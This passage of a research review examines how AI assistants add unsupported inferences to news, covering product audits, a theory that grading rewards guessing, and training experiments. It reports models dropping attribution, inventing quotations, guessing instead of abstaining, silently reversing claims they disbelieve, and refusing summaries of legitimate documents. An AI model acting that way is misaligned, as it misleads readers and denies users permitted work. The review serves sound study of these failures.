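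- Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested in July 2025, received all the documents in its prompt, up to about 923,000 tokens.
- NotebookLM, a Google research tool also tested in July, searches the uploaded documents and attaches citations to its answers.

The broadest question asked for the main arguments for banning TikTok. Another asked for a comparison of the Supreme Court's ruling in *TikTok v. Garland* with a *Washington Post* article about the case. The most specific asked for the ruling's arguments point by point, with testimony, data and page numbers. Gemini and NotebookLM each answered every question three times, using 10, 100 and 300 documents, and ChatGPT answered twice, using 10 and 100. The smaller sets were random samples that always included the ruling and the *Post* article. One of the researchers checked every sentence of the 40 answers.

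Twelve answers (30%) contained at least one hallucination.

| Product | Answers with a hallucination | Average number of hallucinations in those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 4 |
| ChatGPT | 40% | 1.5 |
| NotebookLM | 13% | 3 |

The paper is inconsistent about how many answers Gemini and ChatGPT gave. Its methods section implies 15 for Gemini and gives 10 for ChatGPT, but its results section reverses these numbers. Either way, the rate is 40% for both products (four of 10 and six of 15).

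The methods section is probably right, because ChatGPT's limit on documents explains its lower count. The number of errors also supports this. Hagar and colleagues rated five hallucinations "alarming" and report that these made up 14% of the total, which implies about 36 hallucinations. Six faulty answers from Gemini, four from ChatGPT and two from NotebookLM would contain 6 × 4 + 4 × 1.5 + 2 × 3 = 36. If the counts for Gemini and ChatGPT were swapped, the total would be 31.

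According to the counts in the methods section, Gemini made about 1.6 errors per answer, ChatGPT 0.6 and NotebookLM 0.4. ChatGPT looks as bad as Gemini when measured by the share of faulty answers, but its number of errors per answer is much closer to NotebookLM's.

### Invented descriptions and lost speakers

Most of the errors took one of two forms. In one, the product described a document in a way its text did not support, such as stating that an article was "written for a general audience" or that a filing was "intended for legal practitioners". These are unsupported inferences about a type of document. Court filings usually address lawyers and judges, but a party may also write one with reporters in mind. Such descriptions matter because they suggest to journalists how to read a document before they open it.

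The other common error was attribution loss. One example is the senator's opinion that became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. Hagar and colleagues also describe a case in which a news article quoted a source's concerns and a model presented them as its own. Hedging with a phrase such as "is seen as" did not always help, because it signals that a claim is someone's view but doesn't tell a reporter whose.

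In one of the alarming errors, ChatGPT described a possible ban as American lawmakers' response in kind to Chinese policy. The document it cited did not give this motive, though it is easy to believe because China does block several American social networks. The inferred purpose of the Eastbrook road blockade is the same kind of addition.

Hagar and colleagues' conclusion that models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations" goes a little too far, because they also found several made-up quotations. They don't publish a count for each form of error, so the study gives no rate for unsupported inference alone. Their 64% figure is the share of hallucinations graded moderate (50%) or alarming (14%), although they present it as a share of the faulty responses.

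The evidence that NotebookLM is more reliable is weak. NotebookLM gave two faulty answers out of 15, compared with Gemini's probable six out of 15. If the two products were equally prone to error, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. ChatGPT and Gemini also made errors at every set size on the question comparing the ruling with the *Post* article, so that question probably accounts for half of their ten faulty answers. Hagar and colleagues fairly call their findings directional, but they also advise newsrooms that the choice of tool matters more than prompt engineering, which forty answers on one topic, checked by one person, can't establish.

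### What public broadcasters found

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and others to test ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about news and current affairs. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged more than 3,000 answers on criteria including accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and context.

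The study found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, including serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. The last two figures add up to 51%, so at least 6% of the answers had both problems.

None of these figures is a rate of unsupported inference. Suppose an assistant answers questions about the Eastbrook march using the news item from the start of this report.

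| Problem | Example | Does the item support the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing link | "About 300 people marched on Saturday", with no source given | Yes, but the reader can't check it |
| Outdated fact | "The town plans to close its hospital", after the plan has been dropped | Yes, but it is no longer true |
| Attribution loss | "The council ignored a petition" | No, only that Dahl said so |
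| Unsupported inference | "Police attended the march" | No |

A missing link is a sourcing problem and does not change the statement itself. The 20% figure for major accuracy problems combines hallucinations with outdated information, but an assistant can follow its source exactly and still repeat an outdated fact. A dropped attribution could count as a failure to separate opinion from fact rather than as an accuracy problem. The rate of unsupported inference could also exceed 20%, because a journalist may consider a plausible addition too minor to be a major accuracy problem.

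Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant. The other three averaged about 35%, assuming all four assistants gave the same number of answers. Poor sourcing explains most of the gap, so the gap is not good evidence that Gemini's model makes more unsupported inferences from articles than the others do.

Suzgun and colleagues give another figure for this research, that 51% of answers about BBC content had significant issues. They cite an article from May 2025, five months before the EBU's publication, so the figure presumably comes from an earlier BBC study that the EBU project built on.

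### One in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are machine-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results, with links to web pages. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that about one in nine of the summaries' factual claims lacked support. The study used searches from March and April and appeared in May. Petrova (2026) reported the figure in November, in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*.

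Over 40 days, Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 trending searches into Google and received 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into separate claims, compared each claim with the text of the pages its overview cited, and gave the claim one of five labels.

| Label | Relation to the cited pages | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
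| Vague | A page supports the claim only in broader terms or by inference | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page addresses the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% reported as "one in nine". Xu and colleagues count vague claims as supported, so this figure leaves out some unsupported inferences. For example, one overview said that the 2026 Oscars ceremony would end at around 10:30 p.m. None of the cited pages gave an end time for 2026. One gave 10:30 p.m. for the 2025 ceremony, and another said that the show usually lasts about three and a half hours. The claim depends on the 2026 ceremony running like earlier ones, but it was labelled "vague" and so counted as supported.

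The instructions to the checking model are similarly lenient. In one of their examples, an overview claims that a new iPhone has an improved camera, but the source mentions only "several hardware upgrades". The instructions label this claim "vague" too, although a phone can have hardware upgrades without a better camera. Counting every vague claim as unsupported would raise the rate from 11.0% to 15.4%. That would be too strict for claims that only add precision to something the page supports, so the rate under a strict definition probably lies between these two figures.

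Missing pages also make the 11.0% figure too high. The researchers could not collect pages from social networks or video sites such as YouTube, so a claim that rested on one of these pages would appear to have no support. Of the 9,449 claims labelled incorrect or omitted, 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one such site. If the missing pages supported all of them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. This assumption is generous because an overview may cite a video for one claim and a news article for another.

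Live information also causes false alarms. Overviews on weather take temperatures and forecasts from Google's own data feeds, and the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category, which is mostly weather searches, appeared to have support.

To test the checking model, two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label. The model was right in 98 cases, including all 60 in the three categories that count as unsupported, which is good evidence that its flags are usually correct. The test is weaker evidence about missed errors, because it covered only 20 "clear" verdicts and one of those was too generous. Most claims were labelled "clear", so even a small error rate there matters. If one in 20 of all 82,933 clear verdicts were wrong in the same way, about 4,100 more claims would lack direct support, though one mistake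 in 20 is too little to estimate the true rate.

The rate again depends heavily on whether claims or whole overviews are counted. Although 11.0% of claims lacked support, 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. Overviews averaged about 13 claims each.

The study covers popular searches, about half of which concerned sport. The rate of unsupported claims was lower for politics (6.4%) and health (5.2%). Overviews that cited more credible sites were not noticeably more faithful, as the correlation between the quality of the cited sites and the support for the claims was only 0.045. Choosing better newspapers would therefore probably do little by itself to stop a model from adding to what they report.

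### Six chatbots and the day's headlines

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on news articles that were usually less than a day old. The articles came from six regional BBC services, which publish in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each day for 14 days in February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash turned articles from each service into 25 multiple-choice questions about details such as a figure or a speaker. The chatbots answered the 2,100 questions with web search switched on, giving 12,600 answers in total.

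The researchers also wrote questions with a false premise, based on English-language articles from four of the days. For example, they asked what share of a policy plan the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation", but the article attributed the figure of 53% to the Center for Progressive Reform. These questions had a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

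| Chatbot | Correct answers, ordinary questions | False premises noticed | Correct answers, false-premise questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 36% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

Suzgun and colleagues rightly describe the high scores on ordinary questions as a large advance on earlier tests. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, so its small lead over Grok means little. On the false-premise questions, GPT-5 did barely better than random guessing, which would score 17%. In these questions, the user supplies the false assumption, and the chatbot builds on it instead of checking it. In another example, the question asked about the six survivors of an avalanche. One tempting option described "six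 friends" and three guides, but those nine people were the victims.

Detecting a false premise and answering correctly are separate abilities. Claude detected 78% of the false premises but often chose a wrong option anyway, while Grok often found the right facts without mentioning the mistake. The researchers tested only 100 such questions per model, all in English, so the exact figures are less reliable than those for ordinary questions.

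### Why the chatbots got answers wrong

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 38.8% to a failure to find relevant pages and 32.7% to pages on the right topic that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article said Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot found an English-language page that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. The answer was wrong for the question, although it was faithful to the page the chatbot had found. Such substitutions were common in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other services.

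The category closest to unsupported inference is "inference override", in which a model replaces the evidence it found with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. It accounts for 123 errors, or 8.2% of all errors and about 1% of all answers. Suzgun and colleagues stress that it made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with 5.8% to 9.7% for the other models. But Gemini 3 Pro made few errors overall, so this share amounts to about 28 of its 2,100 answers, or 1.3%. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 0.9% to 1.5%, so Gemini users were not clearly more likely than GPT-5 users to encounter this error.

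These counts are approximate. All three judging models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, and one judge, Gemini 3 Pro, was itself one of the models tested. The categories can also overlap, since a model that fails to find the right article may infer the missing information.

Gemini 3 Pro was asked when a town councillor in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had learned that his wife was safe during a school shooting there. The BBC reported that he heard nothing until after 17:00. Gemini found that the lockdown had started at around 13:20 and that people had stayed inside for "more than two hours", and concluded that he had heard at about 15:30. This assumes that the evacuation came soon after the two-hour mark and that he heard from his wife straight away. Neither follows from the details that Gemini found. A better search would probably have prevented the error, but the model could also have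 recognised that its evidence did not contain the answer.

The test's ordinary questions had five answer options, none of which was "not stated", so a chatbot without the relevant article had to guess or be marked wrong. On one day in April, the researchers repeated the test without answer options, and accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. Even then, a reply such as "I could not find" counted as an error. The results therefore measure how often chatbots answer correctly, but provide little evidence of how often they abstain when they should.

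### When a correct answer hides an inference

A multiple-choice score can also hide unsupported reasoning. When GPT-5 was asked for the rate of gun licences in British Columbia, it found a licence count for 2023 and a population figure for 2019. It calculated a rate of 6.05 per 100 people and chose the nearest option, 6,240 per 100,000, which was correct. But the two numbers it quoted give a rate of 6.96 per 100, so GPT-5 reached the right option through an arithmetic mistake. Its answer still gets the same score as one copied from an accurate report.

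The results without web search suggest that chatbots can answer many questions from general knowledge. The models tested got 51% to 61% of the English-language questions right, although the events had happened after their training. Random guessing would score 20%. If a model knows or infers the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/5. An accuracy of 57% gives k = 46%. Some of these answers follow from older facts about the people and places in the news, but others are probably plausible guesses that turned out to be right. With search switched on, the score does not distinguish such guesses from facts that the model read.

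Some of the official answers go beyond the articles, too. The BBC reported that a television series cost "less than C$5m" per episode, but the option marked as correct was C$5m. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge several problems of this kind and estimate that these problems have a limited effect on overall accuracy.

### Finding the cause of an error

These tests show fairly well what users encounter, because they include the search, the links and the product's own settings. They show much less about the causes. For example, if an assistant tells a reader that police attended the Eastbrook march, that sentence could have arisen in several ways.

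| What happened | Main cause | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant read the Eastbrook item and assumed that police were there | Model | The retrieved text covers the march but does not mention police |
| The assistant read about a different march, which police did attend | Search, and a model that missed the mismatch | The retrieved text concerns another event |
| Another article reported police in Eastbrook, but the assistant linked only to the first item | Citation | The full list of retrieved pages includes the other article |
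| No outlet reported whether police came, and the assistant guessed | Missing source, and a model that did not abstain | A thorough independent search finds no report |

Researchers need the exact text that a product retrieved to choose between these explanations, and commercial products seldom provide it. In the test on BBC headlines, the Gemini models gave redirect links that the researchers' software could not trace to the original pages. For AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues had the cited pages but not whatever else Google's system had read.

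Publishers' restrictions also make the results harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the chatbot test by two of its researchers, reports that 28.5% of Grok 4's answers linked to the BBC, compared with 6.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, 4.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and almost none for the other three. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site, so a company that follows the BBC's rules may be unable to use the article a question was based on. Its chatbot then has to rely on other coverage, and a wrong answer may reflect the company's compliance more than the quality of its model.

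The model may also contribute to the errors attributed to search, which make up over 70% of the total. Suzgun and colleagues note that a chatbot's model helps write the search query and choose among the results. If it searches for "Tumbler Ridge lockdown" instead of the councillor's name, a judge may record a retrieval failure even though the model chose a poor query.

Researchers can narrow down the causes of errors by controlling one part of the product at a time. Hagar and colleagues fixed the set of documents, which ruled out web search as a cause, but ChatGPT and NotebookLM still had to find the right passages in those documents. Suzgun and colleagues switched web search off, which shows how much a chatbot depends on search but not whether the model reads pages faithfully when it has them.

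A more direct test would be to save the retrieved pages and give them to the same model twice, once with an article that answers the question and once without it. Errors that disappear when the article is present probably came from the search or a gap in the coverage, while those that remain probably came from the model's reading. The version without the article would also show how often the model guesses when it should abstain. Al Ameen's test with fictional firms came close to this design, and the passages its models quoted established their answers far more often when an article stated the facts. None of the four studies of real products included such a comparison.

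## Why models go beyond the text: theory and training experiments

Researchers have tried to explain why a model sometimes goes beyond the article in its prompt, using both mathematical theory and experiments. In the experiments, they give a model text that conflicts with what it learned in training, or they change the training itself. Much of this work concerns questions that models answer from memory, so only part of it applies to news.

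### How errors arise in pretraining

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer the most prominent theory. They argue that models start making errors because of how pretraining works, and continue because most tests reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

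In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a large collection of text. It might seem that a model trained only on true statements would write only true statements. To show why it wouldn't, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The language model acts as the judge by accepting every statement to which it assigns more than a set probability. They prove that:

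writing error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − |V| / |E| − δ

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, compares the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements with their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

For birthdays, |V| / |E| is also small, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. A model that misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays would therefore write a wrong one at least nearly 20% of the time. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. In a simplified setting with only such arbitrary facts, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model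 should get at least about 20% wrong, even if all its training text was accurate. Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear many times.

This result applies to models straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered from a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain in the same way.

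### Why grading can reward a guess

Most tests discourage models from abstaining because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one, WildBench, gave partial credit.

Suppose a test asks whether police attended the Eastbrook march, its answer key records what actually happened, and a model assigns "yes" a probability of 60%. Abstaining always scores 0. The expected score for answering "yes" depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

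| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for "yes" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Guess |
| 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

Without a penalty, guessing beats abstaining at any probability above zero. With a penalty of t/(1 − t), guessing pays only if the probability of being right is above t. A threshold of 75% therefore requires a penalty of 3. (The 2025 version prints 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

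For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested how these incentives affect a simple method for reducing errors, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. They applied it to four leading models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The method reduced wrong answers but also lowered every model's accuracy, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the question stated a scoring rule equivalent to a penalty of 1, the method raised all four models' scores. GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

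A developer who chose between methods by accuracy alone would therefore reject one that prevents errors. The experiment doesn't show how often developers have made that choice, or how much of today's guessing results from it. The models also answered from memory, without an article to read.

### What carries over when the source is in the prompt

The argument about rare facts mostly doesn't apply to reading an article, because the article supplies the facts. The model needs the general skill of recognising what a text establishes, and unlike a list of birthdays, this skill has patterns that a model can learn. Failing at it is closer to another kind of error Kalai and colleagues discuss, in which the model is poorly suited to the task. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the prompt contained the whole word.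 The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 counted correctly.

The inequality still holds if "error" means a statement that the article doesn't support, but this assumes that the training texts never go beyond their sources. Matsumaru and colleagues found that published headlines sometimes do, and a model trained on them would learn to add details too. The inequality is also weak when there are few possible answers. If the options are "yes", "no" and "not stated", and only "not stated" is valid, then |V| / |E| is one half, and the inequality implies that the model will make errors only if it misjudges more than a quarter of the statements.

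The argument about grading applies here too, but only to some tests. If the answer key records what happened in Eastbrook, guessing is the model's best strategy. But if the key records what the news item supports, "not stated" earns the full point, so guessing lowers the score even without a penalty for wrong answers. A test rewards unsupported inference when it has no questions that the source leaves open, or doesn't let the model answer "not stated", as with Suzgun and colleagues' ordinary news questions. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about search, where ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

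### What is typical and what the source says

Grading can explain why a model answers at all, but not why it answers "yes", which depends on what the model learned about demonstrations in training. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) mentions one common interpretation, in which the prompt updates the model's prior, meaning its initial probabilities for the possible answers.

Suppose police attend 150 of 200 marches like the one in Eastbrook, and reporters mention them in half of those cases. That leaves 125 articles that don't mention police, 75 about marches they attended and 50 about marches they didn't. A reader of one of these articles should therefore think there is a 75/125, or 60%, chance that police attended, which is the figure in the grading example. The reader could sensibly bet that police were there, but would be wrong to write that the article says so. On this account,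 the error comes from answering a question about the world when the user asked about the text, as Llama did in Lin and Zhang's examples.

Most controlled studies of this competition use texts that contradict what a model has learned, and their results seemed to conflict. Jeripity Venkata (2026) compares two of them in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. Models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time in an experiment by Longpre and others, but followed the text about 96% of the time in one by Xie and others. Longpre's group replaced a name in a passage that otherwise still fitted the original answer, while Xie's group used fluent passages written to support a false answer. Jeripity Venkata argues that this difference in the passages explains the gap.

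Jeripity Venkata then tested five models on 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film, each with an invented sentence that gave a wrong answer. When the sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had first given their own answer, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Well-known facts were harder to override. Under the same conditions, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects but 53.8% of the most popular.

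The instructions mattered most. The models followed the sentence almost every time when told to rely only on the document, but when told to use their own knowledge, they followed it 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) cites other experiments in which models switched between the document and their own knowledge or blended the two.

An article that doesn't mention police differs from these texts because it offers no answer that competes with the model's expectations. Those expectations might therefore have more influence, but Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 experiment by Cheng and others that suggests the opposite. When researchers placed an irrelevant passage before questions that models could otherwise answer correctly, the models disregarded their learned answer in more than 60% of cases.

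Neither kind of experiment varies how typical a detail is while leaving it out of the article. Researchers could delete every mention of police from reports of marches and village fairs, then ask a model who was present. If models mention police much more often for the marches than for the fairs, expectations about these events are the likely cause.

### Unfaithful steps behind correct answers

Reasoning gives a model more opportunities to introduce such expectations. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined this in small models (0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters) that reason before answering. The models answered questions about passages supplied in the prompt, including news articles from the NewsQA dataset.

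Nie and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to judge whether the passage supported each final answer and each sentence of the chain of thought. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on NewsQA, it rated 67.4% of the answers faithful, but only 6% of the chains of thought contained no unfaithful sentence. Even when the researchers counted only the sentences that most influenced the answer, 39% of the chains contained no unfaithful sentence.

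The gap between 67.4% and 6% exaggerates how much less faithful the reasoning was than the answers, because a chain of thought fails if any one of its sentences does. If 20% of sentences were unfaithful, independently of each other, a chain of 12 sentences would pass only 7% of the time. The judge also had to reject any reasoning sentence with unsupported details, while its instructions for final answers focused mostly on contradictions. In the DeepSeek model's reasoning, 21% of sentences were unfaithful when the answer was correct and 41% when it was wrong. About 33% of its answers were unfaithful, so its individual reasoning sentences were not clearly worse than its answers.

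A model can reach a correct answer through unfaithful steps, by using a shortcut or something it already knows. Standard reinforcement learning makes this problem worse. The model tries each question several times and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that earn a reward. If only the final answer is rewarded, every sentence in a correct attempt gets the same credit, including the unfaithful ones. When the DeepSeek model was trained this way, its answers became more faithful but its reasoning became less so.

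Nie and colleagues designed a reward for individual reasoning steps, which they call FaithRL. If the answer is wrong, all the reasoning gets −1. If the answer is right, each sentence gets +1 if Vectara's detector HHEM classifies it as faithful and −1 if not. Repetitive sentences get a smaller reward, since a model could otherwise collect rewards by restating the passage. When the detector finds an unfaithful sentence, the system also cuts the reasoning off just before it and has the model write a new continuation. The two continuations of the same faithful opening can then be compared in training.

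The table shows results on NewsQA. Accuracy is an F1 score for the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

| Training | DeepSeek 1.5B, faithful answers | DeepSeek 1.5B, accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B, faithful answers | Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 34.1% | 92.0% | 53.5% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 74.3% | 28.6% | 81.7% | 53.7% |
| FaithRL | 80.8% | 46.4% | 93.2% | 58.3% |

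FaithRL also reduced unfaithful sentences in the DeepSeek model's reasoning from 21% to 8% when its answers were correct, and from 41% to 14% when they were wrong. The training questions came from other datasets, so these reductions did not come from training on NewsQA.

When training rewarded the steps but left out the second continuations, 58.9% of the DeepSeek model's NewsQA answers were faithful, fewer than before any training. Most of the improvement from the full method seems to have come from comparing a faithful continuation with an unfaithful one.

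These results are the most direct evidence that training affects faithfulness to a text in the prompt, but the judge put contradictions, inventions and unsupported inferences into one category. Nie and colleagues also caution that larger models may respond differently.

### False facts that training rewards

When a model is rewarded for a correct answer, it can also memorize false facts from the reasoning that led to that answer. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models, rewarding only the final answer. One set of questions covered stories and articles from the models' earlier training, and the other covered general trivia.

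The models answered from memory. Only GPT-4.1-mini, which checked their reasoning, had access to the stories or relevant web pages. A "hallucination" in this study is therefore a false statement about a story or the world, not a departure from a text in the prompt. Between 25% and 55% of reasoning sentences contained one, depending on the model and the questions.

Atmakuru and Goyal turned these false facts into multiple-choice questions to measure whether the models learned them. A model might have reasoned, for example, that Mount Everest is in Arizona before correctly naming it as the world's highest mountain. The researchers would then ask where Mount Everest is and count how often the model chose Arizona. For each false fact, they calculated:

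memorisation = average recall after the reward − recall just before it

Recall of false facts from rewarded answers rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false facts from questions that the models did not train on, so it is unlikely that training simply made the models more confident in general. The models also became more likely to generate the rewarded false statements, not just to choose them from a list.

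Retracting a false fact barely changed the increase, which was within 0.2 points of the increase for facts the model never corrected. After the reward, the models also selected "None of the above" 7.23 percentage points less often when it was the right choice.

Models retained false facts most when they came from difficult questions. The training method compares each attempt with others at the same question, so a correct attempt gets more credit when few others are correct. Under the usual formula, a single correct attempt out of eight gets a weight of about 2.6, but if seven of the eight are correct, each gets about 0.4. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this difference reinforces any errors in the rare correct attempt.

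The same process could in theory teach a model to make unsupported inferences about news. If the model assumes that police were at a march and its answer matches the answer key, the reward would strengthen the assumption along with the answer. But the experiment tracked individual false facts, not general beliefs about what usually happens, and it did not give any model an article to read.

### Altering a claim instead of adding one

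A model's beliefs can also change what it reports from a text, even when it has the full text. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the main claim, which models tended to accept in one version and reject in the other. Both versions presented their claim as the finding of a large research project. The researchers asked models to summarise each document and compared how often the summaries reported the claim as written.

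Every model was less faithful to claims it disbelieved, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but many of its failures were refusals, which are easy to see. On safety-related documents, such as those with false health claims, it refused to write a summary 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. A version of Tulu 3, an open model, silently reversed the claim 46.9% of the time.

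Asking for reasoning first made several of the larger models less faithful. The larger Llama's gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude reported 10.3% of the disbelieved claims as written, compared with 66.7% without reasoning, often because it treated the documents as parody or a thought experiment. It also became less faithful to accurate documents. The pattern did not hold for 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. Depending on the model, 37% to 46% of summaries of these posts were unfaithful without reasoning, and 17% to 42% with it. Silent reversals almost disappeared, and models mostly weakened the claims instead.

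Training experiments suggest that some of this behaviour comes from a common training stage in which developers give a model pairs of responses, one marked as better. During this stage, the gap for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points. Zahraei and colleagues repeated the stage on a smaller model, with the pairs rebuilt so that the response marked as better was a faithful summary of the disbelieved claim. The smaller model's gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

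Altering a claim is a different error from adding one. The Eastbrook item doesn't mention police, so a summary that says police came adds a claim. If the item had said that no police came, the same summary would contradict it. The two errors can overlap, as when a model inserts the word "debunked" and so alters the claim by adding a judgement. Weakening "confirmed" to "claims" is almost the reverse of attribution loss, because it adds doubt that isn't in the source.

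The causes probably also differ. Much of the altering concerned health, science and social bias, where developers train models to avoid repeating harmful claims. There is no similar pressure on models to add police to a report of a march. When models answered a question about the document instead of summarising it, the average gap for open models was 30.6 points on safety-related claims but 9.5 on ordinary facts and mathematics. The smaller figure is more relevant to news. It suggests that what models know can override a text even when safety is not involved, but it doesn't show what they do when the text leaves a detail out.

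### Which explanations fit the evidence

If models add details because they are poor at recognising what a text establishes, better models should add fewer. This fits the RAGTruth results, where larger Llama 2 models made fewer errors. If models add details because those details are typical, plausible additions should make up a larger share of the remaining errors as cruder mistakes become rarer. Ramprasad and colleagues found this when they compared GPT-4 and Alpaca with older models. The two explanations are compatible and both fit the published examples, but no controlled experiment has tested either one with a news article that omits the detail in question.

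The mathematical argument for the guessing incentive is sound, but its role in news reading is still conjecture. The models in Al Ameen's test often gave a likely answer when they should have abstained. A habit learned from tests that reward guessing would produce this result, but so would poor judgement of evidence. Researchers would have to train the same model under different grading rules, using questions the source doesn't answer, to separate the two explanations. The theory about rare facts fits unsupported inference poorly, because these inferences can follow common patterns in news, such as police being present at demonstrations. It better explains invented dates and titles.

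It is also unclear whether training models to reason makes them less faithful. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 sources on the related question of whether any single change had improved reasoning while reducing factual reliability, with other conditions matched. It finds no comparison that established this, but stresses that the question remains open. Leaderboard gaps between reasoning models and others can't settle it, because those models differ in many ways.

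Some of Nie and colleagues' results come close to showing such a trade-off. On questions about Wikipedia passages, rewarding only the final answer raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 73.5% to 76.9% but lowered the share of its answers that were faithful from 93.4% to 79.6%. However, accuracy on questions about short passages is a weak measure of reasoning, and the same reward made the DeepSeek model's answers more faithful.

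## What reduces unsupported inference

A fair test of a remedy counts both the unsupported statements it prevents and the supported ones it suppresses, because a model that answered "not stated" to every question would make no unsupported inferences but would be useless. Few published tests count both, and most count all kinds of hallucination together.

### Telling the model not to make things up

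The simplest remedy is an extra instruction in the prompt. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested one on four models in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They inserted invented facts about the characters into long stretches of Balzac's novels, so that the models could not answer from memory, and then gave the models 30-question quizzes. The quizzes measured whether a model could find a stated fact, draw a conclusion that followed from the inserted facts, and avoid making up an answer.

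The standard prompt asked for the most logical answer or a reasonable inference. The strict version added several rules. For example, if the answer was not in the text, the model had to admit that it did not know. Because the standard prompt invites inference, the strict rules might reduce unsupported inference less when added to a neutral prompt.

| Model | Made-up answers, standard → strict | Stated facts missed, standard → strict | Sound inferences missed, standard → strict |
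|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 25.9% → 10.2% | 3.6% → 9.7% | 4.2% → 7.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.3% → 8.8% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 6.4% → 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.5% → 13.0% | 1.6% → 2.0% | 1.5% → 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.8% → 17.6% | 21.3% → 21.2% | 41.5% → 42.0% |

The strict prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's made-up answers by more than half but nearly tripled the number of stated facts the model missed. DeepSeek made up fewer answers and missed hardly any more stated facts, while the other two models barely changed. The "missed" columns include wrong answers as well as refusals. GPT-5 Mini graded all the answers, including its own.

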